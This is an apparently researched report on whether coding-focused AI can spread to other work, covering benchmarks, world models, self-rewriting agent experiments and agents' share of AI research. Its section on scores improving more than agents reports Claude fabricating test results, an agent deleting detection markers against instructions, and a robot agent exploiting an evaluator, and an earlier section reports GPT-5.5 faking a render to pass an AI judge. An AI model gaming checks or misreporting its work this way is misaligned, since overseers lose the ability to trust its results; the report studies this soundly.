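AI models are similarly uneven at office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI regularly do, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 was shown many of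 Epoch's graphics and asked to make another, it put too much information in the chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. But the group had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for an employee.

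Verifiable rewards are a natural explanation, because companies can train most heavily on the tasks they can score most reliably, but there may be others. Open-ended tasks often depend on things that employees know but nobody has written down, and a model could fail at them for that reason however it was trained. Task length alone does not explain the difficulty, since the models' success rate on the mid-2026 version of the index did not fall as projects took people longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to make some digital art that takes people hours.

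### Buying skills one at a time

Reed makes the most developed argument against expecting skill at coding to spread to other work. He thinks AI models become good at what they get to practise, and that companies now supply this practice one skill at a time. They use training environments, which are small simulated workplaces with a task, the necessary files and a way of scoring the result. Mechanize, a company that sells these environments, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If that is how models improve, Reed sees no reason to expect that automating AI research would suddenly make them good at running a company or designing drones.

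Companies also lack training data for most other kinds of work. The internet has vast amounts of code, which is the work programmers actually produce, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is Claude, which can write convincingly about the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Learning faster from each example would not solve the problem, because many tasks have no examples.

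Reed argues that an AI couldn't make up for the missing experience by simulating it, for two reasons. First, an AI in a sealed data center would have no way to tell whether its simulation was accurate, so it might get better at the simulation without getting better at the job. His essay takes its title from this problem, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Second, he thinks some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether customers will like a new product until somebody offers it to them, and an AI can't simulate preferences that people have not yet formed or revealed.

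He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which is slow and expensive. He doesn't think this makes superintelligence impossible, and he admits that parts of the argument are guesswork. If he is right, a lab that automates its own research would still have to acquire most other skills separately, and going from AI that codes to AI that does everything would take much longer than supporters of the strategy expect.

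Supporters can reply that training environments are software, so coding agents can build them. Even without agents, if each environment took an engineer one week, about 200 engineers could build ten thousand in a year, which a large AI company could afford. If agents could do most of the work, the cost would fall, and most of it would be for compute. This would be a third way for coding skill to spread to other fields, and the model would only need to get better at making practice material for its successor.

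This answers Reed's point about the engineer's week better than his point about scoring. An agent can easily build a simulated architect's office, but it also has to be able to tell whether a floor plan is good. Brockman thinks AI can help by grading work against a list of criteria, though he concedes that judging a poem's quality is much harder.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, and the result gives both sides a little support. The judge matched the human pass rate on the older models used to adjust it, but it was far too lenient on two newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge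 has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating the software needed to do that.

But the judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. That is encouraging for the supporters, because reinforcement learning often requires only a judgment of which attempts are better than others. However, these models had not been trained on the judge's scores. If a laboratory used the judge to train a model, the model would be rewarded for every fake the judge missed, and it would learn to produce more fakes like the program that memorized the answers for 2023 and 2024.

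Reed's argument also applies more to some jobs than others. An agent could learn to check whether a floor plan matches the client's measurements without market feedback, but running a company depends much more on how other people react. Few laboratories are as isolated as the data center he imagines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their coding agents to large numbers of people who increasingly use them for other work, and Brockman says OpenAI needs feedback from that use to develop the technology further. So a company that builds a coding agent first may get some of the real-world experience Reed considers necessary, if it sells the agent and its customers share their data.

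An experiment could largely settle the dispute. A laboratory would choose a field in which its model is weak, such as architectural drawing, and have coding agents build the training environments without help from architects. It would train one copy of the model in those environments and another in environments made by human experts, then ask clients to judge the work of both. If the clients accepted about as much work from the first copy as from the second, the supporters' reply would hold for that field. Reed would be right if the first copy improved only on the agents' own scoring.

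Recent results favor the supporters somewhat more than Reed might have expected. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 4 percent when he published his essay in May 2026 to 41 percent six months later. The companies may have made that improvement one environment at a time, as he describes. If so, they can add skills much faster than the image of one engineer fixing one failure a week suggests.

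## Does general intelligence need video and world models?

The jobs that coding agents have begun to do are done on computers. Some prominent researchers think AI must also understand the physical world to become generally intelligent, and that it can't learn enough about that world from text. They want AI to have a world model, which predicts how a scene or environment will change. If they are right, OpenAI may have given up something it needs by closing Sora. Their argument about what general intelligence requires is fairly strong, but it is a much weaker argument against building a coding model first.

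### What a video model can learn

To train a model like Sora, researchers cut a real clip into small blocks, each covering a little of the picture for a short stretch of time, and add random noise to all of them. The model then predicts the noise that was added. Suppose one point in the picture has a brightness of 0.6 and the noise raises it to 0.9. The correct prediction is 0.3, so if the model predicts 0.1, it is off by 0.2. The training software adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce such errors. After enough training, the model can turn pure noise into a new clip.

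The model can remove a little noise from a clip by matching each point to its neighbors, but when noise hides nearly everything, it has to guess what the clip showed, which is easier if it knows something about objects. Peebles, who led the Sora team, thinks this is how the model learned that objects still exist when they are out of sight. He said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that this ability began to appear in the first Sora only once training passed a certain amount of compute.

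His best example is a missed basketball shot. If a user asks for a star taking a free throw, a video model might steer the ball into the hoop to fit the request. Sora 2 usually lets the player miss, and the ball bounces off the backboard. But this is the team's account of its own product, and a realistic bounce could mean only that the training data included many bouncing balls. A harder test would be to ask for something rare in the training videos, such as the same shot on the Moon, and compare the ball's path with the one physics predicts.

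Cause and effect are even harder to learn by watching. In most videos of open umbrellas it is raining, so a model can learn that the two go together without learning that opening an umbrella doesn't bring rain. A child can find this out by opening one indoors. Sora was trained on finished clips, with no way to run that kind of experiment.

Peebles hopes that scientists will one day run biology experiments inside a successor to Sora instead of in a laboratory, though he thinks this would take at least one more big improvement. They would still need real experiments to check the simulation's accuracy, which is the problem Reed raised about simulated work. Peebles also admitted that OpenAI chose some of the training data to make Sora more fun. Users love anime, but it can be poor data for learning physics because it shows impossible things, such as dragons flying.

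### How much video is worth

Peebles thinks video has much less "intelligence per bit" than text but far more in total, because so much video exists. A sentence saying that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain takes about fifty bytes. A video of a pan boiling on a mountain takes millions, and a viewer might never notice the lower temperature.

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, makes a similar argument about children. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of data, about as much as all the text on the internet. For a child awake twelve hours a day, that is about 1.6 million bytes a second. But most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a second earlier. Children born blind also come to understand the physical world, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.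 Touching and moving things may matter more.

A laboratory that is short of chips can't train on all the available video, so it has to consider how much a model learns from each hour of computing. Peebles's remark about intelligence per bit suggests that a model often learns more from text. Video is worth the computing time when useful text runs out, or when it shows something people rarely write down, such as how a towel hangs when you pick it up by one corner.

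### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years there, to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. In a lecture, he called the AI industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). At Davos in January, he said language models had been so successful "because language is easy." They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but they don't deal with the real world, which he said is why people still have no household robots (Fortune, 2026). In Seoul in October, he acknowledged that AI can prove mathematical theorems but said robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

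Robots may also struggle because they have clumsy hands and because there are far fewer recordings of robots doing chores than of people writing. Still, LeCun thinks they need a model that predicts what the world will be like after an action, because "you can use that for planning." A robot clearing a table could compare what would happen if it lifted, slid or tipped a full glass, and choose before touching anything. *From language models to world models*, an explainer from the French data protection authority CNIL, also stresses that LeCun wants a model that can envisage possible futures as well as represent the present.

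LeCun also has a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand tokens are all correct about 37 percent of the time, and ten thousand almost never are. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, concludes from this kind of compounding error that language models are brittle over long tasks.

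But the formula treats every mistake as permanent, and a coding agent can find and fix its own mistakes. Anthropic's models could hardly have formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without doing this. The argument works better for robots, because they can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass.

LeCun isn't defending Sora, either. Goldfeder and colleagues write that "pixels are not state," because the physical world is too rich and too random to predict pixel by pixel. No model can predict every ripple in a river, and a robot wading across wouldn't need it to. AMI's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, turns the visible part of a clip and a hidden part into two short lists of numbers, then learns to predict the second list from the first. The lists can leave out the ripples and keep the current. (Producing the same list for every clip would make the prediction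 trivial, so the designers have to prevent that.) Sora also compresses video, but it has to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, including the ripples. According to Dina, LeCun says AMI's video models can spot physically impossible events. That would be a sign that his method works, though clearing a table would require much more.

### Specialists or one general system

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up on AGI and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, meaning AI that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. They argue that even human intelligence isn't general, and that people don't notice how narrow their own abilities are. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best chess player in history by human standards, but computers play far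 better. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks a brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention.

The paper argues that a system that puts all its resources into one task should beat a system that divides them among many, as AlphaFold did by concentrating on the shapes of proteins. This argument supports a laboratory that builds a specialist in AI research and leaves video to others. It conflicts with Brockman's wish to do as much as possible with one technology.

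However, the theory behind this is weaker than it looks. The paper relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Almost all of those problems are random noise. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and practice at one can help with another, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept.

They also warn that "homogeneity kills research", because almost everyone is now building the same kind of language model. Brockman said nearly the opposite, that random vectors add up to zero but a company whose vectors line up can get somewhere. Both can be right, since one company can concentrate on a single approach while the field tries several.

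### Brockman's "line of sight"

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go. "It is going to go to AGI," he said, and "we see line of sight." He mentioned a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, gave it to OpenAI's model and had a solution twelve hours later. This is good evidence that the model can reason about physics on paper, but it doesn't answer LeCun's complaint, which is about handling objects.

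"Text models" is also a slightly misleading name, since OpenAI kept speech and images in the GPT series when it gave up video.

Many of the researchers who doubt Brockman recommend approaches that don't necessarily require video. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* names several. François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and ranks language models very low. Richard Sutton and David Silver think AI should learn from its own experience instead of from human knowledge. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, now wants to build simulations of human work. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind sides with Brockman. He compares predicting the next token to evolution, a simple rule that produced great complexity when repeated on a huge scale. Evolution shows that a simple rule can produce intelligence, but it doesn't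 show that next-token prediction will.

Brockman's position is less extreme than "line of sight" suggests. OpenAI kept its Sora research for robotics, on a smaller scale according to The Decoder, and Brockman expects robotics to be "a transformative application." He told Kantrowitz that the choice was "about sequencing and timing", not the relative importance of the two approaches. He apparently thinks OpenAI can reach AGI before it has the models of the physical world that it will need for robots.

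### Google's broader bet

Hassabis thinks that language models are part of the answer but that making them bigger won't be enough. In May 2026 he said "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world" and that text-to-video models could be the key to it, according to Semafor. He could also imagine an AI planning in pictures instead of text. In a June interview he doubted that models that improve themselves through text and code alone would reach AGI, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们* (2026). The report connects this doubt to Google's work on the video models Veo and Gemini Omni.

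That is a direct objection to the coding strategy, and it came from inside Google, whose co-founder Sergey Brin had told its AI staff that "code matters most." Google has since moved leadership of its AI work from Hassabis in London to Koray Kavukcuoglu in California, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Hassabis may therefore have less influence over how Google divides its chips.

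So far Google has pursued video and world models as well as language models. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's website listed its Gemini language models alongside Veo for video, Genie for interactive worlds, a robotics model, and SIMA, an agent that learns in virtual 3D worlds. Despite this broad portfolio, Gemini still competes with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is much harder to tell whether the video work has made Gemini better. The website lists Gemini Omni in the Gemini family but Veo and Genie under "specialized models", which suggests that Google still treats at least some of this work as separate. Hassabis's most practical example also comes from outside Gemini. He told Semafor that Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, is testing models that give cars a kind of "imagination" for dangerous situations. Such models could be very useful to a car without making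 Gemini any better at coding.

Google also has a large advertising business and its own AI chips. If it had three times as many chips as a rival and used a third of them for video and robots, it would still have twice as many as the rival for language models. It could then keep up even if the video work did nothing to improve Gemini. Anthropic tried to stay out of video generation and still reached the frontier, so a company evidently doesn't need a video generator to make a leading model today. But today's leading models may not be close to what LeCun and Hassabis mean by general intelligence.

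A fair test would train two models with the same total compute, replacing some of one model's training text with video, and compare them on code, research and physical tasks. If the video model did better only on the physical tasks, OpenAI's strategy of building AI that codes before other products would look sensible.

### What a coding-first laboratory needs

Even if Hassabis and LeCun are right about AGI, a laboratory could be right to build the coding model first. Minimum viable AGI only has to speed up AI research, and most of that research happens on computers. An agent can test a small program by running it, so it doesn't have to predict the result. Prediction matters more when the experiment is a month-long training run, because an agent with poor judgment could waste a lot of compute. But videos of falling objects would probably not teach it to predict how training runs turn out.

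The objection is more serious for companies that expect the coding model itself to grow into AGI, as Brockman does. Steinberger instead expected the AI programmer to build other systems, which could include a world model. Coding agents could write the software for it and perhaps find a better design than today's researchers have. They would still need chips to train it, and if LeCun is right that it must learn the effects of actions, somebody may have to collect that experience with real robots, whose speed is limited by the physical processes they interact with.

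The risk OpenAI takes by waiting therefore depends partly on how much its coding agents speed up research. If they speed it up a lot, OpenAI can return to world models later with better tools. Otherwise, it will have to catch up with companies such as Google and AMI that kept working on them.

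## Experiments in which coding agents rewrite their own software

The most direct test of whether a coding agent can improve AI is to give it its own source code and ask for a better version. Several groups have tried this since 2023. Their agents improved, in one case from solving a fifth of a set of coding tasks to solving half. But nearly all of them improved only the scaffold, the software around the model. There is also only a little evidence that the agents became better at making improvements, which recursive self-improvement requires.

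### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, which would rewrite part of itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* has the agent make the change and then tests it on coding tasks to see whether it helped. "Darwin" refers to the archive of earlier agents, any of which can be used as the starting point for new ones.

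The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Slightly simplified, the loop is:

```
archive = [first agent, with its score]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = pick an agent from the archive
    idea   = have a model read one of the parent's failures
             and suggest one general improvement
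    child  = parent edits a copy of its own code to add the idea
    score  = test child on coding tasks
    if child runs and can still edit code:
        add child and its score to the archive
return the best agent in the archive
```

The loop picks parents at random but favors agents that score well and have few working children. With the experiment's settings, an agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth and has none. This keeps the search from being confined to one family of agents. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

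The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, even to correct one line. One cycle produced a descendant with a command that replaces one exact piece of text and fails if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents built on this version. Other useful changes made the agent retry if it had edited only the tests, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

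After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. This roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had built at the time, which scored 51 percent on the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Much of this gain did not depend on recursion. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent did all the editing. That version reached 39 percent for about $10,000. Letting the improved agents do the editing added 11 points, a little over a third of the total gain, at more than twice the cost. Some of the 11 points may be luck, since the repeated runs they report were on a different test. Better evidence that the editing improved is that 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the first agent did all the editing. Removing the archive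 instead lowered the best score even more, to 23 percent.

### Earlier and later designs

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, was an early program that rewrote its own code. It began as a short program that uses a language model to write several improved versions of another program and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then gave it its own code to improve. It worked only on small algorithmic problems, such as the logic puzzle 3-SAT, and was not a general coding agent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the rewritten optimizer beat the original when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This kind of self-improvement may work only with a fairly capable model.

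*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to real software work at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best agent so far always does the editing, and half of an agent's grade depends on its speed and cost. The agent's SWE-bench score rose from 17 to 53 percent over 15 rounds, but unsteadily, with 47 percent in round 9, 27 percent in round 13 and 53 percent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by seven percentage points, so the exact peak doesn't mean much, but the overall rise is too large to dismiss.

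Both systems assume that an agent that codes well will have descendants that also code well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is only weakly true. The measure used by the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of 0.28 with the success of an agent's descendants on SWE-bench tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own system rates an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants pass together, and this measure had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one agent passes five tests out of ten and its three children pass four each, while another passes four and its three children pass six each. The first family has passed 17 of 40 tests and the second 22, so the system favors the second agent, even though it scored lower than the first.

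The finding also matters for the larger strategy, which depends on better coding leading to better improvements. The two were related in this experiment, but a laboratory that chose its research agent by coding score could easily miss the one that makes the best improvements.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's practical advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine was mostly speed. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, its score rose from 40 to 56.7 percent in 517 processor-hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine took 1,231 to reach 53.3 percent, only two tasks fewer.

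In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the instructions for finding improvements, and no agent could change them. A hyperagent combines the program that does the task with the program that looks for improvements, and it can rewrite both. Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on coding, on predicting which papers a conference would accept, and on writing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. In one run, a hyperagent gave itself a memory. It used the memory to note that one version judged research papers too harshly and another was more balanced, and it planned to combine them.

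| System and task | Start | Best agent | Size of the run | Did the gain carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, 50 SWE-bench tasks | 17% | 53% | About $7,000 | A separate run on math and science questions gained little |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20% | 50% | About $22,000 | Yes: from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | About $5 to test an agent, against $350 on SWE-bench | Barely: about one point with two other models, and from 20% to 24.5% on SWE-bench |
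| Huxley-Gödel Machine, all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8,000 task attempts | Yes: from 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen tasks |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 80 rounds | Most of the scored tasks were new to the agent |
| Hyperagents, paper decisions | 0% | 71% | 100 rounds | The improvement procedure also worked for grading math |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 6% | 37.2% | Same runs as for paper decisions | Yes: trained on walking, scored on raising the body |

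Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages. The systems used different models and tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank them. The zero for paper decisions is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the improvement came from learning the right one. A better comparison is with an existing paper-reviewing agent designed by people, which scored 63 percent.

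### A better scaffold around the same model

None of these agents changed the model it ran on. The last Darwin Gödel agent ran on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first, but it had better tools and a better routine for using them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that builds itself new tools while working on a task, but this also changes only the scaffold.

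Such changes can greatly improve a model's performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 percent with the first, crude scaffold, about the same as its predecessor, and 59.5 percent with the scaffold that the loop produced. The model evidently had a great deal of skill that it couldn't use with the crude tools.

But a scaffold can only bring out skill the model already has. When Robeyns and colleagues ran their loop on competition mathematics and hard science questions, the agent barely improved. It delegated many of the questions to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 87 and 79 percent on the two tests on its own. The first version of the agent averaged 76 percent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some later additions, meant to help with reasoning, interrupted the model's own reasoning. Good models can also make clever scaffolds unnecessary, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds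 for coding tests have become simpler as models have improved.

To improve the model itself, an agent has to change how the model is trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training program, but its designers left this out because training is expensive. They could try 80 scaffolds because testing one usually cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Testing a new training idea usually requires training a model, and an idea that works in a small, cheap model may fail in a large one.

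### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that runs on Gemini models. In the 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had improved some of the software used to train Gemini.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. Gemini generates changes to the code, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go into a database as material for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same procedure for another task. The loop resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but AlphaEvolve edits a program it is given rather than its own code.

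For Gemini, that program was a kernel, a small piece of code that tells the chips how to carry out one operation, here multiplying large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the tables into blocks, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. This took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centers that recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

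Cutting a very large training bill by one percent saves a lot of money, but it is a small speed-up. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter. The agent would have to improve many other parts of the process to make a big difference. The change made Gemini cheaper to train but did not itself make it more intelligent, though Google could spend the savings on a larger model or more experiments.

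Kernels suit this method because a computer can quickly time one and check its answers without training a whole model. People still do much of the work on less clearly defined problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on the use of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and scores would steer it toward valid solutions.

Unlike the self-editing agents, AlphaEvolve helped train the model it is based on, Gemini. Its contribution was small, and people chose the problem and defined success. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a much larger percentage gain, but the gain came from changes to the scaffold around its model, so the next model benefits only if someone puts the new scaffold around it.

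### When the score improves more than the agent

A self-editing loop selects whatever scores best, and sometimes an agent scores well by defeating the test. In a side experiment, researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of stopping its agents from pretending to use tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have run tests it had not run, and even made up the results. The researchers detected this by looking for special markers in the agent's output. One agent got a perfect score after two rounds of changes because it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Agents cheated like this more often when they could see the checking code.

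Cheating was also possible in the main experiment, because the model that diagnosed a failure could see the hidden tests for that task and could have suggested hard-coding the answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The good results with other models also make it unlikely that cheating explains much of the SWE-bench gain.

Even when no agent cheats, random variation in test scores can make useless changes look like improvements. Chen and colleagues show that a loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the current best score will keep about four on average. By the same reasoning, 80 useless changes to an agent that really solves 20 percent of 60 tasks would produce an apparent gain of about 12 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, well above that level. On Polyglot, however, its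 gain fell from 24 points on the 50 tasks used to choose agents to 16.5 on the full test.

Later systems had the same problem. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a 2026 descendant, raised its score on the tasks used for selection from 51 to 93 percent, but gained only 10 and 13 points on two outside coding tests. A system for reading heart recordings kept improving on its own feedback data for three rounds, while its gains on outside tests shrank from 13 points to 3 and then to 0.4. A robotics system kept accepting changes for 123 rounds but never completed its task. Its evaluator counted the robot's hand as having reached an object when the hand touched an invisible sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

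### Do the agents get better at improving?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey published in September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The individual experiments support this conclusion, but the evidence that agents get better at making improvements is weaker than one would expect from the number of papers.

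Chen and colleagues checked 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22 percent tested the results of more than one run of the whole loop, so a lucky run could explain the results in most of the studies. Twenty-six of the 90 claimed that the improver had become better. Testing this requires giving the old and new improvers the same starting agent and budget, then comparing the agents they produce. Otherwise the new improver may look better only because it started with a better agent. Four of the 26 studies made this comparison properly. The Self-Taught Optimizer had mixed results, and in the other three the new improver did better. In one of those three, the new improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

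The auditors did not count *Hyperagents* among the four because its main test transferred the task program along with the improver. The November 2026 version includes a test that transfers only the improver. An improver that had developed on paper decisions and robots had 50 rounds to build an agent for grading mathematics solutions, starting from the original task program. It gained 62 points, while the original improver typically gained nothing. This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can learn something general about making improvements, although the original improver was a weak baseline because it usually failed even to correct the format of the answers.

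The advantage did not clearly last. After 200 rounds in which both kinds of agent could keep rewriting their own improvement procedures, the experienced agents scored 64 percent and those starting from scratch scored 61 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that improving gets harder as scores rise, so the test may have left too little room for a lasting lead. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, which would require the lead to grow.

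## How much of AI research can coding agents do?

At the leading laboratories, coding agents work on the models themselves as well as on scaffolds. They write most of the code and look after many of the training runs, while people still choose the research directions and decide which results to believe. So agents have taken over a large share of the hours spent on AI research. But they have done badly when left to run a whole project, and researchers disagree about how much the work people still do matters.

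### The six phases of making a better model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) lists more than sixty tasks that go into making a leading AI model and sorts them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. A hypothetical laboratory whose model makes mistakes about long documents can illustrate each phase.

People still decide beforehand whether the problem is worth fixing and how many chips to use for it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of agents, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence on its own, because a planning decision can take only a few words. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

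Next, the laboratory has to design a solution, such as training on more long documents or changing how the model stores what it has read. Agents have begun to help with this step. OpenAI researchers interviewed for a November update said people came up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, for GPT-6.2 Astra, the researchers said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

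Agents do most of the work in the build phase, which here means collecting the long documents and changing the training code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's June essay *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI, researchers ask one another for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents are better at some kinds of code than others, though. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

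In the run phase, the laboratory trains the model, and someone has to notice when the training goes wrong. OpenAI's agents did this without help 79 percent of the time. Agents can also repair some failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. (Post-training is the later training that makes a model useful for particular tasks.) OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 81-page document describing the model doesn't mention it.

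Suppose the new model answers slightly more questions about long documents correctly. In the analyze phase, somebody has to find out whether this is luck and whether the model has become worse at something else. Agents can run the comparisons, but people have to check the conclusions, because agents sometimes present a lucky result as an improvement. Somebody then has to report the result to whoever decides what to do next. Agents can write reports quickly, but OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop". Part of this phase may disappear, since AI systems working together might not need a memo summarizing the main findings, as Epoch AI points out.

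Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's own research. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, compared with less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude investigated and rated how much of each kind of task AI does. Claude may misjudge its own role, and the increase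 since February may look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were already close to level 4 in February, a small improvement would have moved them all to level 4.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the automated "research intern" its chief scientist had predicted for that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

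OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether it had met it. Its figures suggest that the intern needs a lot of direction. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, and human interns need help too. But an agent that a researcher has to keep checking for mistakes saves much less time than one the researcher can leave alone overnight.

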